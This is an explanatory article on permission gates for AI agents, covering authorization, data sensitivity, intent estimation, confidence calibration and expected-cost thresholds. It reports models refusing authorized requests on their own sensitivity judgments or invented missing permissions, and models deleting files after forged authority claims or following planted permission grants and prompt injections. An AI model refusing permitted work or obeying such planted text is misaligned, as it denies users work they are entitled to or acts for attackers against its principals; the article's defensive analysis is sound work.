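# Gating AI agents' permissions on uncertain judgments about context

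## What a permission gate decides and what it cannot observe

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task by operating other software, for example to search a mailbox, query a database, run a command or pay an invoice. Before each operation runs, a component called a permission gate decides whether to allow it. The right decision usually depends on facts such as who is asking, what that person has authorized and how sensitive the data is. The gate can look up some of these facts, but it has to infer others from text that may be incomplete or deliberately misleading. Most of the difficulty in gating permissions comes from having to make these inferences.

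### From proposal to execution

The model inside an agent only produces text, some of it as tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a named operation with named arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient, a body and an attachment. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a cycle of five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application's code runs the operation; the application sends the result back; and the model replies to the user or makes more calls. The gate sits between the model's tool call and the code that runs it.

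Everything at that point happens in ordinary software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program surrounding the model enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt affect only what the model attempts. For each call, the program first runs any checks the developer has added, then applies deny rules, rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, and allow rules, in that order. If none of these settles the call, the program passes it to a function the developer writes, which typically asks the user. A matching deny rule blocks the call even if one of the developer's checks has approved it.

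Most gates use some or all of four outcomes: allowing the call, blocking it, asking a person, or permitting a narrower version of it. The runtime in *Agentao* (2026) returns allow, prompt or deny. Anthropic also lets an application approve a call "with changes", editing its arguments before it runs, for instance to add a constraint. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification with five outcomes, which separates sending a call to a human approver from suspending it until more information arrives.

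Choosing which tools an agent has is a much weaker control than checking each call it makes. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools are available. By default, none of them checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant system, LangChain's normal dispatch ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool was available and the arguments had the right format. A gate with the operator's list of verified accounts denied the same call.

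That case is an easy one for a gate, because the deciding fact sits on a list. Often there is no list.

### The policy and the context estimate

Computer security has long treated permissions as rules applied to facts. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a method that grants or denies a request by applying policies to attributes of the user, attributes of the resource, and environmental conditions such as time or threat level. One example rule lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. A "decision point" evaluates the rule and an "enforcement point" carries out the result. The guide assumes that users have trusted identities, but it allows for doubt about attributes. An organization may give an attribute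 a confidence score, based on the authority behind it and how fresh it is, and may use that score in the decision.

A gate for an AI agent needs a policy and a context estimate, and either can be wrong while the other is right. The policy states which actions to permit in each context, where the context is the set of facts on which the permission depends. The context estimate is the gate's conclusion about which context it is in. Let $\pi(a,c)$ be the policy's output for action $a$ in context $c$. The gate receives only evidence about $c$, so it forms an estimate $\hat{c}$ and applies $\pi(a,\hat{c})$. Whenever $\pi(a,\hat{c})$ differs from $\pi(a,c)$, the gate wrongly permits or refuses the action, even if the policy is well written.

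*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of simulated company tasks, makes a similar distinction. An action is either authorized or not, depending on the organization's rules and the complete state of the world. The agent's evidence at a given moment can support "allow", "deny" or "unknown", and "unknown" describes only the evidence.

### The contact file

Suppose an office assistant, an agent that can read a company's messages and send email, reads a message asking it to email a client contact file and proposes the tool call. The named requester may be an employee or a contractor, and the file may be internal or confidential. The message may be genuine, or it may be planted, meaning that someone else wrote it to steer the assistant. Company policy lets employees email both kinds of file and contractors only internal ones, but a planted message doesn't authorize any action.

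| Requester | File | Genuine message | Planted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Internal | Permit | Forbid |
| Employee | Confidential | Permit | Forbid |
| Contractor | Internal | Permit | Forbid |
| Contractor | Confidential | Forbid | Forbid |

Three of the eight contexts permit the email. Suppose a contractor genuinely asks for a confidential client list, and the gate classes the file as internal because its name and opening lines look routine. The gate looks up the correct row for its estimate, finds "permit", and the email sends the list outside the company. If the gate instead misclassifies an employee as a contractor when the file is confidential, it blocks legitimate work.

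Other mistakes do not change the verdict. When the requester is an employee and the message is genuine, the gate can be completely wrong about the file's sensitivity and still give the right permission. The file's sensitivity changes the verdict only for a contractor's genuine message. Whether the message is genuine changes the verdict in three of the four rows, so a gate with limited means of checking should check that first, at least under this policy.

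*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on almost the same situation. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include forwarding a client contact list to a colleague. The scenario has two versions, in which the user's prompt and the memo are identical, byte for byte, and only a header added by the surrounding software differs. In the first version, the header identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague, and in the second, as an outsider whose identity the software could not verify. The agent should email the list in the first version and refuse in the second.

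Without authorization information, ten models carried out both halves 55% of the time across 135 such pairs. They got both halves right in 5.8% of pairs, which is random variation, since they had no way to tell the halves apart. When each document was labeled with its author and the prompt listed the session's permissions, they got both halves right in 49% of pairs. The missing information therefore explains much of the failure, but not all of it.

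The header in that experiment is an attested fact, meaning that the surrounding software verified it and no model had to infer it from text. Attested facts are the most reliable basis a gate has for a decision, but real systems may not deliver them to the place where the decision is made. Siu and colleagues traced the code of four related open-source agent runtimes and found that none passed the model a stable user identity or a list of what the user may do.

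### Three facts that are hard to establish

Authorization depends partly on identity, which a login can establish, and partly on authorization scope, which is the set of actions and targets that the user or organization has permitted. People rarely spell out this scope. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 143 actions that went beyond what a benchmark's answer key permitted. In 132 of them, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so reading that text more carefully would not have revealed it. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that it may delete only the user's own.

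The sensitivity of data can be just as unclear. The contact file may carry no label, or the agent may have copied its contents into a harmless-looking summary. The agent's earlier actions also matter. In an example from Errico, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales for the company's leadership, the agent queries a customer table, and it then proposes an email to an outside address. The agent is allowed to query databases and to send email, but doing one after the other could disclose personal data. A gate that checks only the email call would have no evidence of that risk.

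The remaining fact is whether the request has a benign purpose, and the evidence for this may come from an adversary. Prompt injection is text planted in content that an agent reads, meant to make the agent follow someone other than its user. It works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the technology has no inherent distinction between the two. The post also warns, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, that engineers may never fully eliminate prompt injection the way they can with SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda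 had already found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

The NCSC suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase plays on the confused deputy, a classic computer security problem in which a program holds authority on behalf of many parties, and a party without that authority induces the program to use it. That party need not be malicious, since a contractor who honestly believes that the contact file is internal creates the same problem as a thief.

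Gathering more evidence before deciding can itself be a violation. In one scenario from Zhao and Lin, an accounts agent must check that a new payee has passed verification before it opens the payee's confidential bank record. Some agents opened the record while they were still checking, so although they correctly refused to pay once they found that verification had failed, they had already read a record they had no right to read. Premature reads like these made up 78.3% of the violations in the benchmark's unauthorized cases, while wrong decisions after the agent had gathered enough evidence made up 9.3%. A gate therefore has to cover reading as well as sending and paying, and it may have to decide whether a record is off limits without opening it.

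### Three forms of estimate

A context estimate can be a single label, a probability or a set of possible contexts. The choice determines how much of the estimate's uncertainty the gate can take into account when it decides.

Suppose a verified login shows that the requester is a contractor, and the gate estimates a 70% chance that the file is internal and a 70% chance that the message is genuine. If the gate reduces each fact to its most likely label, it gets "contractor, internal, genuine", and the policy permits the email. If it keeps the probabilities, and the two uncertain facts are independent, it can multiply them to get a 49% chance that the email is authorized. The email is then slightly more likely to be forbidden than permitted, even though each uncertain fact is probably favorable on its own. What the gate should do with this probability depends on a threshold and on the harm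 a wrong permission would cause.

A set-valued estimate lists the contexts that the gate cannot rule out, called its context set. Here the login has ruled out the four employee contexts and left four contractor contexts. Only one of these, in which the file is internal and the message is genuine, permits the email. The set does not show which of the four is more likely, but it immediately shows that they differ on whether the email is permitted and which facts would settle the question.

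Existing designs resemble each form, though none matches the scheme exactly. In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model receives one proposed call with its arguments and answers "allow" or "deny", denying by default when it is uncertain. Its answer combines policy and estimate, so a denial may mean a clear violation or only thin evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) describes a model that drafts the permissions for a task and attaches a risk score and an uncertainty between 0 and 1. If either exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a security officer. In the paper's worked cases, a routine sales summary gets an uncertainty of 0.10 and proceeds, while an unfamiliar security incident gets 0.75 and goes to a person. The uncertainty represents the model's doubt about its own plan, which is not quite the probability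 of a context, and the paper leaves checking it against real error rates to future work.

The monitor in *CAGE* (2026) takes the data that a tool has returned and checks whether the next action would be authorized under every variation of that data within a stated range. Cases that it cannot certify go to human review.

### Two ways to be wrong

Whatever form the estimate takes, a gate that allows or blocks can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of unauthorized actions that the gate allows. The false-block rate is the share of authorized actions that it blocks. Yang and colleagues recorded these counts for the automated permission checker in Claude Code, on software operations tasks where the requests often left the scope unstated:

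| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Authorized actions | 33 | 19 | 52 |

The miss rate is 13/24, or 54%, and the false-block rate is 19/52, or 37%. These rates need to be read together, because a gate can reduce its miss rate to zero by blocking everything, or its false-block rate to zero by allowing everything. A gate that blocked a random 40% of calls would, on average, have a miss rate of 60% and a false-block rate of 40%. The two rates add up to 100% for any such random gate, compared with 91% for the rates in the table. With so few actions, Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the checker was telling the two classes apart.

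The two rates also don't account for how common unauthorized actions are. In the table, 13 of the 46 allowed actions were unauthorized, about 28%. If only ten of 1,000 calls were unauthorized, a gate with the same rates would let through about five of those and block roughly 360 legitimate calls, and an operator would probably switch it off within the day.

Calls that the gate sends to a person fit neither column until the person answers, so the two rates should be reported with a third figure, the share of calls that interrupt someone. A gate also cannot correct failures in which the agent never makes a call it should have made. Siu and colleagues calculated that if a perfect gate blocked every unauthorized call in their benchmark, models given full authorization information would still handle both halves of a pair correctly only 63% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the models did not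 complete the action that they were authorized to take.

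## Estimating authorization, data sensitivity and intent

Software can confirm some of the facts that a gate needs. For example, a login service can check who the user is, and a records system can store a file's classification. A model has to infer the rest from text. Software can confirm much of what matters for authorization, some of what matters for data sensitivity, and very little about a request's purpose, so the model has to guess least about authorization and most about purpose.

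### Claims of authority in text

A document can claim to come from an administrator no matter who wrote it. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested how models handle such claims. A file-management agent had a record in its stored memory telling it to preserve the files. Leong added a second record, styled as an official notice, that ordered it to delete them. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool in every trial. Without the forged claim of authority, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. In a separate test, all ten models that Leong tried carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

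Those rates come from fixed wordings and a system prompt that did not forbid deletion, so they represent a bad case. The average rate over 50 varied wordings and 29 models was 1.21% by the scoring rule Leong had set in advance, and 20.2% if any delete call counted.

An attacker who can write to the agent's memory still cannot change what the surrounding software verifies. Leong therefore built a check outside the model that accepted only signed memory records and limited deletions to the files that a signed token covered. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. This result follows from how signatures work and does not measure how well the check would withstand a determined attacker. A party holding a valid token still got the agent to delete files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials, and the check could not tell whether those deletions were appropriate.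 An attested fact establishes only what the software checked, so a sender's verified name does not establish whether the sender may have the file.

### Authorization

Two attested facts do most of the work in deciding whether someone has authorized an action. A source label marks each document or tool result with its author and records whether the software verified that author. A capability list sets out the actions that the user's session may take. In SudoBench, the benchmark behind the earlier memo example, Siu and colleagues combine them in one rule. If action $a$ needs permission $s(a)$ and $L$ is the session's capability list, then

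$$a \text{ is authorized} \iff s(a)\in L \ \text{ and the content that prompted } a \text{ has a trusted source.}$$

The benchmark's 135 pairs of scenarios fall into three groups of 45. In the first group, a verified user requests an action that the user's permissions cover in only one half of the pair. In the second, the request appears in a document, written by a verified colleague in one half and an unverified outsider in the other. In the third, the document always comes from a verified colleague, but the capability list permits the action in only one half. Nothing else changes within a pair. A model passes a pair only by getting both halves right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

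Siu and colleagues ran ten models under several conditions, with these average results:

| What the model receives | Both halves right | Authorized actions completed | Unauthorized actions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization context | 5.8% | 61.0% | 40.1% |
| Source labels | 20.1% | 63.2% | 54.4% |
| Capability list | 45.9% | 61.0% | 83.3% |
| Both | 49.3% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| Both, plus a perfect block on unauthorized calls | 62.9% | 62.9% | 100% |

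Each kind of context helped mainly where it determined the correct answer. Source labels raised the pass rate from 6.2% to 49.6% on pairs in which the document's author changed, and had no significant effect on the other two groups. Capability lists raised the pass rates of those two groups from 4.9% to 51.8% and from 6.2% to 50.2%. But on the pairs in which the author changed, six of the ten models did worse with both kinds of context than with source labels alone, mostly because they completed fewer authorized actions.

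Context cut the miss rate from about 60% to 14%, but models failed 37–39% of authorized requests under every condition. Blocking calls cannot fix these failures, because a model that declines to send a file makes no call for the gate to allow.

The value of a gate therefore varies considerably with the model it is applied to. With full context, Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but avoided only 32% of unauthorized ones, and passed 17.0% of pairs. A gate that blocked every unauthorized action and no authorized ones would raise that pass rate to 79%. GPT-5.4 and three other models avoided 98–100% of unauthorized actions but completed only 33–61% of authorized ones, so the same gate would barely improve their pass rates.

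To find out why models failed authorized requests, Siu and colleagues audited 500 of the failures. The most common stated reason, in 22% of them, was that the resource was sensitive ("this is HR data"), with no mention of any authorization signal. In another 12%, the model claimed that a permission was missing, though nothing in the software's output indicated this. Adding capability lists to source labels changed the reasons models gave more than it changed how often they failed. Appeals to sensitivity fell from 27% of failures to 18%, while claims of a missing permission rose from 4% to 15% because models misread the lists. With full context, 15% of failures were not refusals but runs that hit the benchmark's five-turn limit. Excluding those runs raises the completion rate to 66.7%.

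When the model cited sensitivity, it let an inference override an attested fact. The software had already established that the user could have the file, but the model declined because of its own impression of what the file contained.

None of the four runtimes that Siu and colleagues audited gives the model a stable user identity or a list of permissions. OpenClaw determines whether the sender is its owner, but uses the result only to block owner-only tools. NemoClaw adds a list of chats that may reach the agent and otherwise inherits OpenClaw's prompt. SecLawAI shows the model a chat number and an unverified first name, which two senders could share. IronClaw tracks each user internally but does not show the model that information. Siu and colleagues found no check in any of the four that compares a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the content that prompted it.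 OpenClaw's security policy assumes a single trusted operator. The design is defensible for that operator's own messages, but much weaker once the agent reads documents that other people wrote.

The capability list is the easier of the two facts to enforce, because the software can look up the permission and block the call without consulting the model. Enforcing a source label requires knowing which piece of content caused the call, so the software has to track information as it passes through the model. Until a runtime can do that, the label is only text in the prompt, which the model may ignore. Siu and colleagues also planted false labels and false permission grants inside documents while the genuine ones were present. Models followed the forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never followed one, but DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 false grants. A gate that reads the genuine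 list directly would avoid this problem.

The scenarios take place in one fictional consulting firm, although the same pattern appeared in 45 more pairs set in a fictional hospital. The answer key also assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent a task, so some scenarios labeled "authorized" would be violations in an organization where only the user may do that. A capability list contains only the rules that someone has written down, and many everyday tasks have few written rules.

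### Data sensitivity

The same data may be shared with one recipient but not another, which a label like "HR data" misses because it treats sensitivity as a fixed property of a file. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an account called contextual privacy, which judges a flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions attached to sharing it. For example, a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. On this account, an agent's permission to read something does not imply permission to send it. An office assistant may need the client contact file to answer an employee's question, but have no permission to copy two of its lines into a message to a supplier.

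A gate that works this way has to check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, since an email with a harmless subject line can have anything in its body. It also has options besides refusing outright. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a senior manager and a junior analyst ask an agent for the same summary of a quarterly financial report. The manager gets specific figures and client information, while the analyst gets a general overview with the sensitive figures left out and the client names masked. The paper proposes this approach but does not test it.

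Much of the evidence about a flow can come from attested sources, such as a classification label, the recipient's account or the owner of a folder. When no label or rule covers the case, a gate may try to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues studied how well this works. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data that a tool requested, participants could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it.

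Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but 22.2% of requests about finance. Within travel alone, the figure was 50.8% for a weather tool and 17.8% for a cloud drive, which was used in the scenarios to fetch documents such as passport scans and visa records. A gate that assigned one sensitivity level to all travel requests would misjudge many of them.

Wu and colleagues' predictor gives a language model the user's past decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy and AI. It adds suggestions from a second model, which finds users with similar histories, like a film recommendation service. The language model then returns "allow" or "deny" and a confidence score. On questions held out from its examples, it was right 85.1% of the time, with a miss rate of 15.2% and a false-block rate of 14.8%.

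A baseline for that accuracy is a gate that allows everything. Because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data were grants, such a gate would be right 69.3% of the time but miss every refusal. With no history for a user, the predictor was slightly less accurate, at 66.9%, but had a far lower miss rate of 30.6%. Adding decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%. Accuracy also varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth whom the system predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth whom it predicted worst. It was no better than chance, at 49.0%, for one user whose choices varied sharply from one domain to another.

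Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by predicting only when the confidence score reached 0.91, but this left 74.1% of cases without a prediction. Out of 1,000 requests, a permission gate with this threshold would decide about 259, get roughly 15 of those wrong, and refer the other 741 to the user.

The predictor would probably perform even worse in a live system than in this test. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, because the other options require a new decision each time. When the task needed the data, those two answers made up less than half of participants' choices. The cases the test left out, where participants were hesitant, are also likely to be the hard ones.

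Treating predicted consent as permission is also a problem because people consent to things they would be better off refusing. When participants mistakenly thought that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers will reproduce the mistake. The problem is worse in a company, because an employee's willingness to send the client list doesn't establish that the company permits it.

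### Intent

Purpose is harder to establish than either of these, because people can make the same request for opposite reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix the vulnerabilities or someone who wants to exploit them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why closer reading may not help. Let $H$ mean that the purpose is harmful and let $t$ be the text of the request. Then

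$$\frac{P(H\mid t)}{P(\text{not } H\mid t)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}\times\frac{P(t\mid H)}{P(t\mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction compares how often harmful and benign requesters would write this text. If they would write it equally often, the fraction is 1 and the text doesn't change the estimate. An openly malicious request makes the fraction very large, but an attacker who knows this will write what a defender would write. That leaves the first fraction, the odds before anyone reads the request, which a gate can change by finding out who is asking.

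This is roughly what AI developers now do for security work. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a known vulnerability. The default version flags the chat or declines, and directs the user to the verified-access program. An individual needs a paid plan and a hardware security key to join, and OpenAI limits requests to systems that the user owns or is explicitly authorized to test.

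Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, divides access into three tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and confirming reported vulnerabilities. Individuals show a government photo ID, and organizations also supply registration details. The middle tier covers authorized attacks on systems to test them. Only organizations can apply, and they must document their testing work. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. The top tier is for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. The program forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and anything with a stated malicious intent.

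Verification of this kind confirms a fact about the person, which the provider then treats as evidence about their purpose. That evidence is imperfect, because a verified tester can point a tool at a system whose owner never agreed to testing, and a thief can use a verified account. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the enterprise version of its program, that the identity checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it keeps its other safeguards running. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain data for monitoring and can withdraw access, which gives verified users a reason to avoid misuse. It also warns approved users that its safeguards may still refuse work that their tier allows.

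Age checks follow a similar pattern but rely more on inference. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the user's active hours and their stated age. When the estimate is uncertain or information is missing, the service defaults to its more restricted version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the prediction can override the birth date a user entered, but a user who proves adulthood through an outside identity service regains full access, and OpenAI then stops running predictions on that account. A permission gate could likewise start with an estimate, restrict access when the estimate is uncertain, and permanently replace the estimate with an attested fact when one is available.

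This arrangement corrects false blocks much better than misses. An adult mistaken for a teenager has a reason to complain and a quick remedy, while a teenager mistaken for an adult has neither, so complaints will reveal false blocks and almost no misses. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age estimate had classified minors as adults 12% of the time. A cautious default protects these minors only if the model's output marks their cases as uncertain.

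### Extracting a model's uncertainty

Suppose the gate uses a language model to judge whether the client contact file is confidential, and the judgment must come with a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to get that probability by how much computation and what access to the model they require.

The most direct way uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. If it must answer "yes" or "no", the gate can read off both probabilities and take

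$$p=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

Estimating the model's confidence from its token probabilities takes a single run, but not every commercial service gives developers access to them. Asking the model to state its confidence in words takes about as much computation and works with any model.

Repeated sampling also needs only the text. The gate sends the model the same question $k$ times and uses the share of "yes" answers, which takes $k$ times the compute. If the answers are longer, the gate must first group those that mean the same thing, which is awkward for actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls may return different results if something has changed in between. A gate can avoid most of these problems by asking narrow questions with a fixed set of answers.

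A gate can also query several models and compare their estimates. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the file is confidential. Their average is 0.5, the same as if all three had given 0.5. However, the wide spread suggests that at least some of the models are misjudging the evidence, whereas agreement on 0.5 suggests that the evidence is thin. When the evidence is thin, checking the file's classification record is more useful than querying another model. Models can also agree on a wrong estimate because they share a blind spot.

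Agreement between repeated runs can mislead in the same way, because it measures how consistently a model responds and cannot reveal that the input lacks the deciding fact. In SudoBench, the two halves of each pair give the model identical input when there is no authorization context, so they amount to two runs of one prompt. Models carried out the action both times in 55.2% of pairs and neither time in 34.4%. A sampling method would treat this agreement, in about 90% of pairs, as high confidence. But exactly half of the requests were authorized, and nothing in the input indicated which half, so the correct probability of authorization was 50%.

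These scores should be calibrated before a gate uses them as probabilities, so that about one in ten of the cases given 10% turns out true, but often they aren't. Lin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that stated confidence tends to be too high and to cluster at round numbers. They also recorded agents' stated confidence during real tasks of up to 50 steps and found that it did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

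The choice of method matters, but the research does not show that one is best. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on the other. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research suggesting that stated confidence can be the better measure for models trained on human ratings of their answers, particularly on multiple-choice questions. It also cautions that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stated confidence is usually the worse measure for models trained with reinforcement learning, in which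 a model learns from rewards for good outputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. A developer who switches to a newer model therefore can't assume that the same confidence score indicates the same chance of being correct.

Access to tools can also affect how confident a model is in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, either web search or the ability to run code, and measured its average stated confidence on questions it got wrong with and without the tool. Search raised this average on one set of factual questions, from 0.879 without search to 0.948 in a version trained to use it. Running code lowered the average on a set of mathematics problems, from 0.971 to 0.890. Xuan and colleagues attribute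 the difference to the tools' output, since search returns noisy text while code returns a definite result.

If the pattern carries over to permissions, a gate that searches a mailbox for signs of approval may become more confident without becoming more accurate. A query to the access-control database should behave more like running code. The experiment covers one small model and no permission decisions, so it is only a reason to test for the effect.

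Training can reduce the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues rewarded agents for correct answers and penalized misplaced confidence. In one version, an answer with stated confidence $q$ receives a reward of $y-\lambda(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A wrong answer given with full confidence gets the lowest reward. Across three small models, this kind of training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68%.

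Even a poorly calibrated score can be useful for deciding which cases to automate, as long as answers with higher scores are right more often. The permission predictor of Wu and colleagues relied on stated confidence, and its accuracy rose with the threshold. In a version without suggestions from similar users, answers with a score of at least 0.90 were right 89.9% of the time, close to what the scores implied. But these were decisions about consumers' own data, and only 18.8% of cases reached that score.

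## Gating on a probability

A gate needs a rule for acting on a probability, and the right rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A 2% chance that an action is unauthorized matters far more if the action transfers money than if it saves a draft.

### The expected-cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is unauthorized. Let $L$ be the loss from running an unauthorized action, $B$ the loss from blocking an authorized one, and $a$ the loss from asking a person. Suppose for now that the person always answers correctly, although real reviewers make mistakes. The expected loss is then $pL$ for allowing the action, $(1-p)B$ for blocking it, and $a$ for asking, whatever the answer.

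The gate should choose the cheapest of these. Asking is cheaper than allowing when $a<pL$, which means $p>a/L$. It is cheaper than blocking when $a<(1-p)B$, which means $p<1-a/B$. As long as $a/L$ is smaller than $1-a/B$, the rule is

$$\text{allow if } p\le\frac{a}{L},\qquad \text{ask if } \frac{a}{L}<p<1-\frac{a}{B},\qquad \text{block if } p\ge 1-\frac{a}{B}.$$

In the contact-file example, suppose that leaking the file is 1,000 times as bad as interrupting someone to ask, and that wrongly refusing to send it is 10 times as bad as interrupting them. Then $L=1000$, $B=10$ and $a=1$. The gate should ask when $p$ is between 0.001 and 0.9, allow the email when $p$ is lower, and block it when $p$ is higher. For the contractor whose request had a 49% chance of being authorized, $p$ is 0.51. The expected harm is 510 for allowing the email, 4.9 for blocking it and 1 for asking.

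If nobody is available to ask, the gate compares only $pL$ with $(1-p)B$, which are equal at $p=B/(L+B)$, or just under 1% here. An agent working overnight should therefore block the email at a level of doubt that would only lead it to ask a question during the day. Asking can be worthwhile only if $a$ is less than $LB/(L+B)$, or about 9.9 in this example. If $a$ is 10 because the one person who knows the answer would have to be woken, the gate should never ask.

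The three-way rule comes from statistics, where C. K. Chow published a version in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it for two classes. A classifier whose penalty for abstaining is $c$ should abstain when the probability lies between $c$ and $1-c$. Setting $L=B=1$ and $a=c$ in the rule above gives the same range. According to the paper, a classifier doesn't need the exact probability. If $c$ is 0.2, it makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96. Similarly, the contact-file gate needs accurate estimates only near 0.001 and 0.9.

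An agent can act as if it were applying a rule of this kind but weighing errors differently than its operator would. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as calling a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it exceeds $c^+/(c^-+c^+)$, where $c^+$ is the loss from an unnecessary call and $c^-$ is the loss from omitting a necessary one. If an omission seems nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, the agent will call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed.

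They then gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. Every model called more tools than the requests strictly required, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many on average. The excess was close to zero for precise requests and much larger for vague ones. This fits the threshold model, because a vague request makes more tools look possibly relevant, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the language models compute such a threshold. Their benchmark is also based on a literal reading of each request, so some users might have welcomed the extra calls. Still, the result is a good reason to set $L$ and $B$ outside the agent.

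### Thresholds for each action

If someone can undo an action, $L$ is smaller, while $B$ and $a$ may stay the same. Only the lower end of the asking range then moves. The costs below are invented, but they show how far it can move:

| Action | $L$ | $B$ | $a$ | Allow up to | Block from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the contact file | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Share it through a revocable link | 20 | 10 | 1 | 5% | 90% |
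| Save the email as a draft | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| Pay an urgent invoice | 50,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.002% | 99.8% |

The revocable link can still cause some loss, because the recipient may download the file before anyone revokes access. Asking about the draft is never worthwhile, because even an unauthorized draft does less harm than an interruption. The gate could allow the payment without confirmation only if its estimator could reliably establish that fewer than one in 50,000 such calls is unauthorized. No current estimator can do that, so in practice the gate would require confirmation for nearly every payment.

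With a single threshold for all these actions, the agent would ask too rarely about some and too often about others. Suppose it must ask the user whenever $p$ exceeds 1%. It would send the contact file without asking at $p=0.5\%$, accepting an expected loss of 5 to avoid an interruption with a loss of 1. It would also interrupt the user about a draft at $p=20\%$ to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

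*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a policy that varies with the type of action, the amount at stake and the source of the instruction. If the instruction comes from the person the agent works for, the agent can read and draft whatever the amount and make updates below a set amount, but orders, payments and deletions always go to a reviewer. If the instruction comes from retrieved content, the policy blocks irreversible actions and sends even reads to a reviewer, because someone may have planted the content. The thresholds are supposed to follow the ratio of harm to review cost, which is $L/a$ in the notation above. The book acknowledges that this policy creates review queues.

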